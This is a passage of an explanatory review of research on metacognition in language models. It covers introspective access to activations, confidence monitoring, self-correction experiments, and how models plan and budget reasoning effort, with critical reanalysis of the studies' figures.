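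The models improved as they saw more examples. They did best when the direction corresponded to the difference between moral and immoral sentences. Directions with no obvious meaning were harder to report, especially if the activations varied little along them. Even on the directions they could report, the models did much worse than an ideal observer with access to the same activations. Li and colleagues conclude that models can monitor only a small part of what happens inside them, and call this part a "metacognitive space".

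The researchers also asked models to produce the activations that went with a given label, either while writing a new sentence or while processing one the researchers had chosen. Models could shift their activations in both cases, but much less when they could not choose the words. The effect was generally stronger in larger models.

A simpler explanation for some of these results is that the model relies on the text of the examples. A sentence about theft is recognisably immoral, so anyone who reads the examples could learn to label it without access to the model's activations. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) makes this objection and argues that the earlier experiments did not ensure "privileged access", meaning access to information that only the model has. Similarly, a model that can write its own sentence could imitate the examples, and the words it wrote would then produce the activations.

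*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) confirms that such imitation explains at least part of the control when models write freely. When the sentence was fixed, three of ten models still showed a small but statistically significant effect. The evidence for monitoring is a little stronger. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers altered a model's internal state and found that its reports about that state changed too. A model only matching patterns in the text would have given the same reports. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

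### Judgements of learning and long reasoning

The student in the history example judged on Wednesday whether she would still know a date on Friday. Huff and Ulakçı tested earlier GPT models on such judgements of learning, and according to Liu and colleagues, the models largely failed. It is unclear whether newer GPT models or other companies' models would do the same.

It is also unclear what a judgement of learning should predict for a model. The student's memory fades between Wednesday and Friday, but a model can reread a fact while it is in the prompt and usually loses it completely once it is removed. A useful equivalent might be to judge whether the model will still find and use a detail after reading another hundred pages.

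Sha and co-workers, whose results Liu and colleagues summarise, found that long reasoning can make models more accurate but less able to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Sensitivity also fell when they trained small models on the written reasoning of larger ones. One possible cause is that models become almost certain of an answer after reasoning their way to it, even if the reasoning was bad. Ackerman similarly found that models in thinking mode put nearly all their probability on one option, which left little variation in confidence to measure.

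In a rough comparison from the battery, the version of Qwen 80B that reasons at length had an average withdrawal gap of 1.5 points, against 29.5 for the version that answers more directly. But Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5 with reasoning and DeepSeek without it, and GPT-5's M-ratio was clearly higher on two of their three tasks. Long reasoning therefore doesn't always damage self-monitoring, and the training that goes with it may matter as much as the length. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* similarly argues that a model's confidence depends on where its ability comes from as well as how much it has.

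### People and models compared

Steyvers and Peters find that people and models both tend to be overconfident. Given the same task, the two can be about equally good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and both can improve with training. Their confidence may also arise in a similar way. One theory holds that people feel sure when the candidate answers that come to mind agree, which resembles estimating a model's confidence from how much several sampled answers agree.

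The differences are harder to measure. Psychologists generally think human confidence comes from a second assessment of the evidence, separate from the one that produced the answer. Steyvers and Peters suspect models may not make such an assessment unless prompted. Models are also more likely than people to mix up their own beliefs with a speaker's. If a speaker says something is "probably" true and a model is asked how sure the speaker is, the model's own opinion may affect its answer.

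Liu and colleagues also describe experiments by Cash and co-workers in which people who had finished a task adjusted their confidence to fit how they had done, while models struggled to do so. However, Cash and Oppenheimer found that GPT-5 was about as good as people at describing how much weight it had given to different factors in a decision, though GPT-4o was worse.

In some comparisons models had better sensitivity than people, for example when predicting the results of American football games. Many of these experiments used fewer than 50 questions, which is too few to measure sensitivity precisely. If a model got 30 questions right and 20 wrong, an AUROC of 0.70 would have a margin of error of about 0.14. The larger studies by Ackerman, Cacioli and the Servajeans had no human participants, so they compare models with each other or with an ideal observer. An M-ratio of 0.90 is good compared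 with an ideal observer, but it doesn't show that a model monitors itself better than a person would on the same task.

### Having a signal and acting on it

An outside program can use a model's confidence to select answers that are much more likely to be correct. In the trivia study, Cacioli had a program keep only the half of each model's answers with the highest token probabilities. Accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.0% for the basic version of Llama 3 8B and from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma 2 9B. The gain was larger for models with more informative confidence. Training can also make confidence more informative, although *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the benefit often didn't extend beyond the subject used for training.

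Models have been much less successful at using the signal themselves. A model that plays the Delegate Game well makes its team more accurate than either the model or the teammate alone. Of the models Ackerman tested, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this, with gains of 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two sets of questions. Most teams did substantially worse than their better member would have done alone.

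Part of the problem seems to be that some models hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record. GPT-5, tested without its thinking mode, was the most extreme case. Also, when models chose to answer a question themselves, nearly 30% of their answers differed from the ones they had given outside the game, so a model's earlier uncertainty may have been a poor guide to how sure it was during the game.

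The sixth part of Cacioli's battery seems to show the same gap between signal and action, but the evidence is weaker. Before answering each question, a model could choose to answer directly for full credit, ask for a hint and get half credit if it was right, or decline for quarter credit. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had been the most selective about withdrawing its answers, answered 98.6% of these questions directly. Cacioli interprets this as a sign that the model monitors its answers afterward but doesn't regulate its choices beforehand. However, Sonnet's score implies that it got about 65 of the 72 questions right. Since a hint halved the credit, answering directly was nearly always the best choice. Even if Sonnet had identified exactly which six or so questions it would miss, asking for hints could have gained it only about three points out of 72.

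Models do adjust to risk when the prompt tells them about it. Servajean and Servajean repeated their three tasks with a warning that one of the two possible answers would have very serious consequences if wrong. In most cases the models then gave that answer less often, and GPT-5 did so in every task. The models seem to have mostly switched the answers they were least sure of. If they had switched answers at random, regardless of the evidence, their d′ should have fallen, but it showed no clear change in 23 of 27 comparisons.

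Some models use their internal confidence to decide what to do. Gemma 3 27B, for example, relied on it when deciding whether to answer. But this often fails when a model has to work out for itself what the stakes are or whom to trust. An engineer can avoid some of these failures by stating in the prompt how serious a mistake would be, or by having a separate program decide what to do when confidence is low.

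## Evaluating: finding and repairing one's own errors

A low confidence score indicates that an answer may be wrong, but it doesn't identify the mistake or fix it. Evaluating, the last part of Brown's cycle, involves doing both. The student in the history example can mark her mock exam against the textbook, but a language model often has to check its answer without any outside reference.

### Four steps that can fail separately

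Suppose a model has to solve this problem: "A shop buys 6 boxes of 24 pens. It throws away 18 broken pens and sells the rest for $2 each. How much money does it take?" The model writes this (invented) solution:

1. 6 × 24 = 144 pens
2. 144 − 18 = 136 pens left
3. 136 × $2 = $272

The subtraction is wrong. There are 126 pens left, and the shop takes in $252. The model has to complete four steps to reach this answer by evaluating its work.

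| Step | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect an error | The model doubts $272 | It rereads the solution and approves it |
| Locate the error | It picks out line 2 | It blames line 1, which is correct |
| Attempt a repair | It recalculates 144 − 18 as 126 | It recalculates it as 116 |
| End with a better answer | It carries 126 through to $252 | It corrects line 2 but still answers $272 |

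The last step can also introduce an error when the original answer was correct. A model that reviews every answer might change a correct $252 to $272.

A model can also reach $252 without evaluating anything, by solving the problem again and happening to get the subtraction right. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found signs of this on 500 of the harder problems in GSM8K. GPT-3.5 recognised 137 of its 168 wrong solutions as wrong but corrected only 45 of them. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 15 of its 148 wrong solutions and corrected 43, so at least 28 of its corrections were to errors it had not recognised when asked. Li asked the models to judge only their wrong solutions, so GPT-3.5's high score might just reflect a tendency to call solutions wrong. DeepSeek fixed 5 errors out of 30, which is too small a sample to support Li's conclusion that stronger models are worse at repairing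 their errors.

Researchers disagree about how much it helps a model to know where an error is. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Tyen and co-workers in which models could not find an error but could repair it once they knew where it was. The benefit was much smaller in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026). GPT-4o mini corrected 16.9% of its wrong solutions when told only that they were wrong, and about 20% when hints pointed to the suspicious words.

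A bad hint about where an error is can be worse than no hint. GPT-3.5 corrected 26 solutions instead of 45 when Li gave it its own guess about the error's location, and Haiku's total fell from 43 to 19. Li writes that these hints hurt every model, but DeepSeek's total rose from 5 to 8. The format of the reasoning may help. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, found that models located errors more reliably when they had written their reasoning as separate, complete thoughts.

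### Errors that models overlook in their own work

When a model fails to suspect an error, it may lack the knowledge to spot it, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by putting the same mistake either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. Tsui then calculated a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error ÷ accuracy after the user's error)

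If a model reaches the right answer after 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own, its blind spot is the relative drop, 65%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models often already had the information needed to correct the mistake.

Tsui had planted these errors, though, and the result was much weaker for uncorrected errors that models had made themselves. When Tsui presented those as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to recognize the rest as errors.

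Chen and colleagues planted false claims such as "5 × 16 = 96" in a model's reasoning, then repeated them as a user's message, the output of a tool or a stored memory. Llama 3.3 70B never explicitly rejected the claims when they appeared only in its own reasoning, but it rejected 86.7% of those presented as memories. Claude Sonnet 4's rejection rate rose from 53.3% to 93.3%. Each figure comes from 30 trials. Merely setting the claim apart from the surrounding text produced part of the effect.

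Chen and colleagues counted only explicit rejections, but models often reached the right answer without mentioning the earlier mistake. The new labels therefore made errors more visible without making final answers more accurate. This suggests that a model can repair an error without showing the repair in its written working.

### Metacognitive Prompting

Wang and Zhao (2023), in *Metacognitive Prompting Improves Understanding in Large Language Models*, made an early attempt to get models to evaluate their answers by imitating human introspection. Their method puts five instructions in a single prompt:

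1. Understand the text.
2. Make a preliminary judgement.
3. Critically assess that judgement, and reassess it if unsure.
4. Confirm the final answer and explain it.
5. State a confidence from 0 to 100% and explain it.

The third instruction covers suspecting, locating and repairing an error, but offers no method for any of them.

Wang and Zhao tested the prompt on Llama 2, PaLM 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using 600 examples from each of ten language-understanding datasets. The prompt beat ordinary chain-of-thought prompting on every dataset, by 1.4 to 7.0 points on the main measure when averaged over the four models. The largest gain was in finding unfair clauses in terms of service. Wang and Zhao reported the best of several runs, so the smaller differences are hard to trust, and all four models are long out of date.

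Their analysis of the errors is more useful today. They attribute 68.3% of the errors specific to this prompt to "overthinking" and 31.7% to "overcorrection", in which the model abandons a good first judgement. In one case, a model had to decide whether "excite" means the same thing in "Excite the neurons" and in a sentence about fireworks exciting a crowd. It first correctly said no. On reassessment, it decided that both sentences were about triggering a reaction and changed its answer to yes, giving its confidence as 90%.

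The stated confidence was also a poor guide. Wang and Zhao counted anything above 75% as high.

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 55.6% | 5.1% |
| Wrong | 32.5% | 6.8% |

They took this as a sign that the models usually assessed themselves accurately. But the models expressed high confidence in about five out of six of their wrong answers. If confidence is treated as simply high or low, these figures give an AUROC of about 0.54, barely better than guessing.

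### Think²: Brown's cycle as a prompt

In *Think²*, Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026) argue that Metacognitive Prompting relies on intuitions about introspection, and that a prompt based on an established theory should work better. They turned Brown's planning, monitoring and evaluating into phases the model must write out. For school arithmetic, the model classifies the problem, outlines a strategy and predicts what kind of number the answer will be. It then carries out the plan, checking any step that seems complex, and compares the result with its prediction.

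In the pen problem, a model could predict that the shop will take in less than $288, the price of all 144 pens. This check is sensible, but the wrong answer of $272 would pass it.

Elenjical and colleagues tested two 8-billion-parameter models. Llama-3-8B has no special training in reasoning, while Qwen3-8B reasons at length before it answers. The tests covered school arithmetic (GSM8K), predicting a program's output (CRUXEval-O), writing short programs (MBPP), questions that invite popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA), reviewing an earlier answer (CorrectBench) and competition mathematics (AIME). The table gives the percentage scores for the prompt based on Brown, a plain prompt, chain of thought (CoT) and Metacognitive Prompting (MP).

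| Test | Llama, Brown | Llama, plain | Llama, CoT | Llama, MP | Qwen, Brown | Qwen, plain | Qwen, CoT | Qwen, MP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 69.55 | 80.71 | 77.98 | 74.26 | 91.65 | 91.72 | 90.89 | 88.38 |
| CRUXEval-O | 5.12 | 5.25 | 25.62 | 3.38 | 55.88 | 55.50 | 55.75 | 56.50 |
| MBPP | 66.51 | 64.64 | 69.79 | 67.92 | 79.39 | 74.94 | 85.25 | 73.07 |
| TruthfulQA | 51.16 | 49.57 | 49.82 | 49.20 | 50.67 | 49.94 | 50.06 | 53.00 |
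| CorrectBench | 68.14 | 52.91 | 75.02 | 74.86 | 82.56 | 79.03 | 82.15 | 82.56 |
| AIME | 1.29 | 1.29 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 5.89 | 4.82 | 4.93 | 5.57 |

Brown's cycle mostly hurt Llama's performance. With it, Llama scored 11 points lower on GSM8K than with the plain prompt, and 20 points lower on CRUXEval-O than with chain of thought. Elenjical and colleagues suggest that the required phases distracted a model with no training in long reasoning.

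They correctly report that with Qwen the Brown prompt came first or second on every test. But on MBPP it came second by almost six points, behind chain of thought, and on CorrectBench it tied for first with Metacognitive Prompting, the method that Brown's theory was supposed to improve on. Its only outright win was on AIME, where every score was below 6%. A limit of 2,048 tokens probably held those scores down, since a reasoning model can need far more than that for a competition problem. The AIME scores may partly show which prompt helped Qwen finish within the limit.

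CorrectBench is the test that comes closest to measuring evaluation, because the prompt gives the model a previous answer to review. Elenjical and colleagues emphasise that Llama scored 68.14% with the Brown prompt and 52.91% with the plain one. Chain of thought scored higher than both, at 75.02%.

*Think²* also seems to have used only one of the seven collections in CorrectBench, CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), who built CorrectBench in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, chose the seven to cover commonsense, mathematics and programming.

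Another problem is that the Brown prompt for CorrectBench tells the model to review the previous answer only if there is a clear reason to doubt it, and to prefer that answer unless another option is clearly better. The other three prompts don't include this advice. The advice would make a model keep more of the previous answers, right and wrong, whether or not Brown's phases had any effect. Elenjical and colleagues don't report how many of the previous answers were right, so we can't tell from the scores how many errors each prompt repaired or introduced.

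### What did the raters reward?

The headline claims of *Think²* come from a separate study with human raters. Volunteers at the researchers' institute compared 580 pairs of Qwen's written reasoning on GSM8K and CorrectBench questions, without being told which prompt had produced which. Excluding ties, they judged the Brown version more trustworthy in 84.1% of pairs, more self-aware in 84.2%, and preferable for practical use in 80.0%.

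Greater accuracy can't explain preferences this strong. The raters found errors in only 4.1% of the Brown traces and 7.4% of the others, so most pairs contained no error. On the full tests, Qwen was less than one point more accurate with the Brown prompt than with chain of thought, but raters who had a preference chose the Brown trace as more trustworthy 82% of the time.

The raters may have responded to the appearance of careful checking. They judged self-awareness by looking for explicit self-monitoring, which the Brown prompt tells the model to write. Hiding the prompts' names also did little to disguise them if one trace had sections for planning, monitoring and evaluating. A better test would include traces with the same headings but empty or mistaken checks, to see whether raters still preferred them.

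There is better evidence of real checking in what happened after an error. Elenjical and colleagues tracked how far each trace got.

| | Brown prompt | All other prompts | Chain of thought only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 24 | 43 | 12 |
| Explicitly aware of an error | 15 | 22 | 7 |
| Correct diagnosis | 14 | 12 | 4 |
| Attempted repair | 13 | 20 | 7 |
| Better answer | 12 | 7 | 3 |

The "threefold increase in successful self-correction" compares 12 of 24 errors corrected with the Brown prompt to 7 of 43 with the other prompts. The 43 include 20 errors made with the plain prompt, only one of which led to a better answer. On GSM8K, the plain prompt asks for only the final number, so the model has little room to show a correction. The Brown prompt's success rate is twice that of chain of thought (12 of 24 against 3 of 12). If those two prompts were equally good, a gap that large would still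 occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

With the other prompts, models often noticed that something was wrong but couldn't say what, while with the Brown prompt they gave a correct diagnosis in 14 of the 15 cases where they noticed a problem. If this held up in a larger study, it would suggest that the phases help most with locating errors. The study doesn't show whether the phases would do better than Metacognitive Prompting, which isn't named among the prompts the raters compared.

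### Using the cycle only when it seems necessary

Elenjical and colleagues also tried to avoid long reflection on easy questions. In their "MetaController", the same model first reads the question and replies FAST or SLOW. If it replies FAST, the question gets the plain prompt; if SLOW, it gets Brown's cycle.

This raised Qwen's CRUXEval-O score slightly, from 55.88% to 57.88%, but lowered its MBPP score by 3.5 points. Llama's score on CorrectBench fell from 68.14% to 57.34%. Elenjical and colleagues think the router mistook short questions for easy ones. Based on the scores, the router appears to have sent roughly 70% of the CorrectBench questions down the fast route.

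On GSM8K the router seems to have made the opposite mistake. Llama's scores with all three slower prompts were exactly the same with and without the router, so it probably sent nearly every problem to the slower prompt. But the plain prompt worked best for Llama there. A good router needs to predict which method will work for a given model, which depends only partly on how difficult the question is.

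### The case against self-correction

Researchers were debating whether models can correct themselves before *Think²*. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review their answers with no outside feedback, and accuracy generally fell. GPT-4 went from 95.5% on GSM8K to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on CommonsenseQA, which *Think²* seems to have used for CorrectBench. The wrong options in CommonsenseQA often look relevant, so asking a model to find problems may be enough to push it towards one of them.

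Huang and colleagues traced earlier reports of success to three flaws in the experiments:

- **Help from the answer key.** Some systems, including Reflexion, used the correct answers to decide when to stop. With that help, GPT-3.5 rose to 89.7% on CommonsenseQA.
- **Unequal effort.** Copies of a model that debated with each other beat a single attempt, but they used more responses. With nine responses each, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K and a simple majority vote scored 88.2%.
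- **A weak first prompt.** In one writing task, the request for a revision explained the requirements better than the original request did. When Huang and colleagues moved that information into the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8% and revision lowered it to 75.1%.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on puzzles whose answers a simple program can check. The model had to make 24 from four numbers, colour a network so that no two linked points had the same colour, and plan how to stack blocks, with either ordinary or disguised names for the actions. The table shows how many of 100 problems it solved.

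| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Program replies "wrong" | Same question up to 15 times, program picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 28 |
| Colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Blocks | 40 | 55 | 60 | 68 |
| Disguised blocks | 4 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

GPT-4 checked colourings badly because it rejected 113 of the 118 correct ones it was given. In terms of the four steps, it suspected errors almost everywhere, so its suspicion was little evidence of a real error.

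With a reliable checker, GPT-4 did about as well when it tried again without feedback as when it got feedback. Detailed feedback helped mainly on the ordinary blocks task, where naming the first error raised the score to 87. Most of the gain therefore came from letting GPT-4 guess many times and using a program to check the guesses, which is evidence against the idea that it was learning from its mistakes.

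### Outside checkers and training

Outside checkers are the most dependable answer to these objections, but each catches only some kinds of error. A calculator would catch 144 − 18 = 136. It would miss the error if the model forgot the broken pens and then did the arithmetic correctly. In Tie and colleagues' tests, Reflexion with outside tools did better than a single attempt on all six collections. Without the tools, it did worse on five of the six, by 10 to 19 points.

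A checker can also help in less exact subjects. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could look up evidence, it corrected 47.1% of its wrong answers on three difficult question sets and changed 4.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. When it relied on questions it had written for itself, the figures were 40.8% and 7.5%.

The other response is to train models to check themselves. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) describes two such methods. SCoRe rewards a model for improving its answer over several turns, and ReVISE teaches it when to stop and when to revise. Tsui's results suggest why ordinary models need such training. More than half of the examples used to fine-tune them contain no correction markers such as "wait" or "however", while the typical example in two collections of reasoning models' output contains 30 or more. Fine-tuning a model on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced its blind spot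 by 76%.

Models trained to reason already do much of this checking before they answer, so another prompt can add less. Chen and colleagues found that the reasoning model gpt-oss-20B rejected 76.7% of the false claims planted in its own reasoning, and that relabelling the claims made no significant difference. Tie and colleagues found that extra correction methods did little for DeepSeek-V3. But training doesn't make reflection reliable. Liu and colleagues cite work by Lu and co-workers in which reasoning models reinforced their own mistakes while reflecting on them.

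### What newer experiments found

By 2026 the claim that models cannot correct themselves was too broad. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models without outside feedback and found that the results depended heavily on the task. On logic puzzles with explicit conditions, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6% without changing any correct answers to wrong ones. It could test each proposed solution against the conditions, much as an outside program would. On a set of hard multiple-choice reasoning questions, it changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. In the word game Codenames, it replaced its first clue about 99% of the time and scored worse.

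These experiments don't address all of Huang and colleagues' objections. Stav and colleagues compared revision with a single attempt, so a majority vote with the same number of responses might have done as well. *Refining Over Resampling* combines the two approaches by having a model repair several separate attempts and then taking a vote.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, shows why the same skill at repair can help one model and harm another. The change in accuracy depends on how often the model was right in the first place:

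change = share wrong × repair rate − share right × spoiling rate

Suppose a model repairs 30% of its wrong answers and spoils 4% of its right ones. If it starts at 60% accuracy, it gains 0.4 × 30 − 0.6 × 4 = 9.6 points. If it starts at 90%, it loses 0.6 points, because it has few errors to repair and many correct answers to spoil. As models improve, they have to be more careful about changing their answers, or revising will lower their accuracy.

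Zhang tested 29 open models on reading, arithmetic and causal reasoning. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. Llama-3.1-8B had one of the largest gains, rising from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, but Meta reports 84.5% for the same model on that benchmark. The low starting score looks like the weak first attempt that Huang and colleagues warned about. Even with this gain, the model changed 44 of its 230 correct first answers to wrong ones.

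One remedy is to revise only when the first answer looks doubtful. Zhang trained small programs to make that decision using signals such as the model's confidence. On yes-or-no reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% with its first answers, 72.3% when it revised them all and 86.0% when the program chose which to revise. But on causal reasoning, Qwen3-Coder-30B scored only 56.1% with the program, compared with 83.7% when it revised every answer. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the records don't establish that every program was tested on questions it hadn't been tuned on. Deciding when to revise is also harder than ordinary confidence monitoring, because the program has to predict whether the model will repair the answer, and the model may not be able to improve a doubtful one.

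## Planning: choosing a strategy and deciding how much effort to spend

To decide whether to revise an answer, a model has to predict what more thought would achieve. It faces a similar problem before it starts, when it decides how to approach a question and how long to work on it. Psychologists call these decisions planning, but language model researchers also use the word for something else.

### Three meanings of "planning"

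Suppose the history student has to write an essay on the causes of a war. She might list four causes to cover in order, decide to write a draft from memory before opening her notes because she knows that this suits her, and allow two hours for the essay and one for the treaty dates. Listing the causes breaks up the task, so it belongs to the object level. Only the other two, choosing how to work and dividing her time, are metacognitive in the psychologists' sense, because they regulate her thinking and so belong to the meta-level.

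*Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (2023) uses a prompt that tells a model to divide a problem into subtasks and then carry them out. In the problem about the pens, the model would plan to count the pens, subtract the broken ones and multiply by the price. This helps the model avoid skipping steps, but does not require it to judge its own thinking.

*Self-Discover* (Zhou, Pujara and colleagues, 2024) combines two kinds of planning. The model selects from a list of ways of thinking, such as critical thinking and working step by step, then assembles its selection into a structure to follow. The selection is metacognitive, while the finished structure is closer to an outline of the task. With GPT-4 and PaLM 2, the method beat chain of thought by up to 32% on difficult reasoning tests, but this does not show which part helped.

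Meta-Reasoning Prompting, from *Meta Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2024), is the clearest case of choosing a strategy. The model reads the question, picks one reasoning method from a fixed pool and applies it. This choice may require little self-knowledge, since the question alone can suggest a suitable method. *Chain of Mindset* (2026) objects that approaches like this use one strategy for the whole problem, although different parts may need different ones. Its system chooses a style of thinking at each step.

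### A worked example of effort

Suppose a model has to answer 100 questions and can think fast, using 1 unit of compute per question, or slowly, using 5. It gets 95% of the 80 easy questions right either way. It gets 30% of the 20 hard ones right when it thinks fast and 80% when it thinks slowly. A program called a router first reads each question and chooses between the two modes.

| Policy | Questions it thinks about slowly | Right answers | Cost |
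|---|---|---|---|
| All fast | None | 82 | 100 |
| All slow | 100 | 92 | 500 |
| Perfect router | 20 hard | 92 | 180 |
| Imperfect router | 10 hard, 8 easy | 87 | 172 |
| More cautious router | 16 hard, 32 easy | 90 | 292 |

The imperfect router sends half of the hard questions and a tenth of the easy ones to slow thinking. It uses almost as much effort as the perfect router but achieves only half of the improvement over always thinking fast. An engineer could make it send more questions to slow thinking, as in the last row, but it would then waste more effort on easy ones. To get more right answers without using more effort, the router has to recognise hard questions better, so the quality of its planning depends on how well it monitors difficulty.

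The router needs to predict how much slow thinking would help, as well as recognise which questions are hard. If ten of the hard questions were beyond the model however long it thought, sending them the slow way would waste 40 units. Metcalfe and Kornell make a similar point about students with their "region of proximal learning". The *Think²* router seems to have failed even at recognising difficulty.

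### Meta-R1: a small model supervising a larger one

Dong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-R1*, built a system on Nelson and Narens's two levels. A reasoning model with 14 or 32 billion parameters works on the problem, and a much smaller model, with 1.5 or 3 billion, supervises it in three stages:

1. **Planning.** The small model lists what the problem gives, what it asks for and any constraints, then rates it easy, medium or hard. The rating determines a limit on the number of reasoning steps and one of three strategies: full chain of thought, a terse version, or answering without written reasoning.
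2. **Checking during the work.** A program counts words that often accompany calculations ("let", "assume") or changes of approach ("wait", "alternatively"). If they become too frequent, or if too long has passed since the last check, the small model looks for errors. When it finds one, the system inserts advice into the larger model's reasoning.
3. **Stopping.** If the larger model reaches its limit, the system inserts a sentence saying that it has finished thinking, which makes it answer.

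Dong and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, competition problems from AIME and a 500-problem collection called MATH500. With the 3-billion-parameter supervisor, the 14-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 84.0% to 87.0%, and its average output fell from 5,691 tokens to 3,941. Across all the versions, the savings ranged from 24% to 33%. (The abstract describes a reduction "to" 15.7–32.7%, but the results show a reduction *by* about a quarter to a third.)

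They also removed each stage in turn, using the smaller supervisor.

| Version | GSM8K accuracy (%) | GSM8K tokens | MATH500 accuracy (%) | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All stages | 95.9 | 691 | 94.5 | 2,903 |
| No planning | 95.7 | 983 | 94.2 | 3,307 |
| No checking during the work | 94.5 | 650 | 93.8 | 2,770 |
| No forced stop | 95.8 | 971 | 94.4 | 3,096 |

Planning mainly saved effort. Without it, the system wrote 42% more on GSM8K and 14% more on MATH500, but accuracy fell by only 0.2 and 0.3 points. Removing the forced stop had similar effects, perhaps because the difficulty rating saves tokens largely by setting the limit. No version gave every problem the same limit, so these results don't show whether the rating itself was useful.

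S-GRPO, which uses no supervisor and trains a model to stop reasoning early, scored nearly as well as Meta-R1 with its smaller supervisor. S-GRPO averaged 84.7% with 3,194 tokens, and Meta-R1 averaged 85.7% with 3,831.

### Learning to predict the cost before starting

Meta-R1 does not train its models to work together. *ReMA* (2025) trains two models jointly by reinforcement learning, which adjusts them according to rewards for their results. One model plans, monitors and revises the strategy, and the other writes the detailed solution. Separating the two models does not guarantee that the planning is metacognitive, because the planner can still write an ordinary list of subtasks.

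In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a single small model to estimate whether a problem was worth attempting. The model received three mathematics problems and a single token budget to share among them. Before each solution, it had to predict whether it would need fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512, or choose to skip the problem.

Zhao and colleagues trained the model in two stages. They first fine-tuned it on its own correct solutions, labelled with their actual length, and taught it to skip problems it repeatedly failed. They then used reinforcement learning, giving a point only when the answer was right and the predicted length was in the correct range. For comparison, they trained another version in two similar stages but based the reward only on whether the answer was correct. The table shows the average number of right answers out of three when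 harder problems came first.

| Version | 1,024 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Trained on correct answers only | 1.19 | 0.68 |
| Trained to predict its costs as well | 1.12 | 0.93 |

Most of the gain came from training the model to score well under a token budget, which did not require it to state any predictions. Predicting token use improved the score with a budget of 512 tokens, which was tighter than the model had trained on, but slightly reduced it with 1,024. Explicit estimates may therefore help most when a model has to ration its effort in unfamiliar conditions.

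In 87% to 92% of cases, the length of the model's solution fell within the range it had predicted. This doesn't necessarily show that the model predicted how hard each problem was, because it could also match its prediction by writing a solution to fit the range.

### Stopping when more thought no longer helps

A limit set in advance cannot adjust to how the work goes. *MetaCtrl* (2026) describes a controller that reads the reasoning at the ends of paragraphs and then lets the model continue, asks it to be more concise, tells it to include only the necessary steps, or tells it to finish. Each intervention is a short sentence added to the reasoning.

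Other systems decide what to do after each complete attempt. The system in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* uses the model's reports about itself to decide whether to trust an attempt, try again, stop, or combine several attempts. The model's monitoring then guides control, but only through a separate program.

Under De Sabbata and colleagues' rule, a model should sometimes be stopped while it is still unsure, because more thinking would not improve its answer enough to justify the extra computation.

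### Dividing a budget between problems

Effort spent on one problem can also leave less for another. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. Each model saw every question and its point value at the start and had one token budget for the whole exam. It could answer in any order and skip questions.

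The models mostly worked through each exam from top to bottom. The correlation between the printed order and the order of work was 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation between a question's points and the effort it received never exceeded 0.11 on average. In exams of 20 questions, the five open models did substantial work on only 40% of the questions, and two versions of DeepSeek-V4 did so on 23% and 29%.

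They also spent effort where it could not help. In one set of ten-question exams, the models spent 32% of their tokens on questions they had failed even when given each one alone with a much larger budget. When the hardest questions came first and were worth the least, the DeepSeek models still largely followed the printed order, and they scored 16 to 19 points lower than when the easy, valuable questions came first.

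People do this better, at least in some experiments. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) cites evidence that people put more effort into planning when the stakes are high, as the theory of metareasoning predicts.

Fan and colleagues then told the models to plan how to use the budget. The open models went from working on 40% of the 20 questions to 54%, but they still followed the printed order and gave little weight to points. Giving each question a separate, equal share of the budget raised every model's score above what it got with its unprompted choices, by 5 points on average. Part of that gain may have come from the models seeing one question at a time.

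In *TRIAGE*, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026) had 20 models plan how to use a limited number of tokens before solving any problems. Each model received groups of about 30 problems in mathematics, science, programming and other subjects, with a budget of half the tokens it had used when it attempted every problem in the group. It had to choose which problems to attempt, in what order, and how many tokens to allow for each. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta scored each plan using the model's earlier attempts, on a scale where a random order scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 1.

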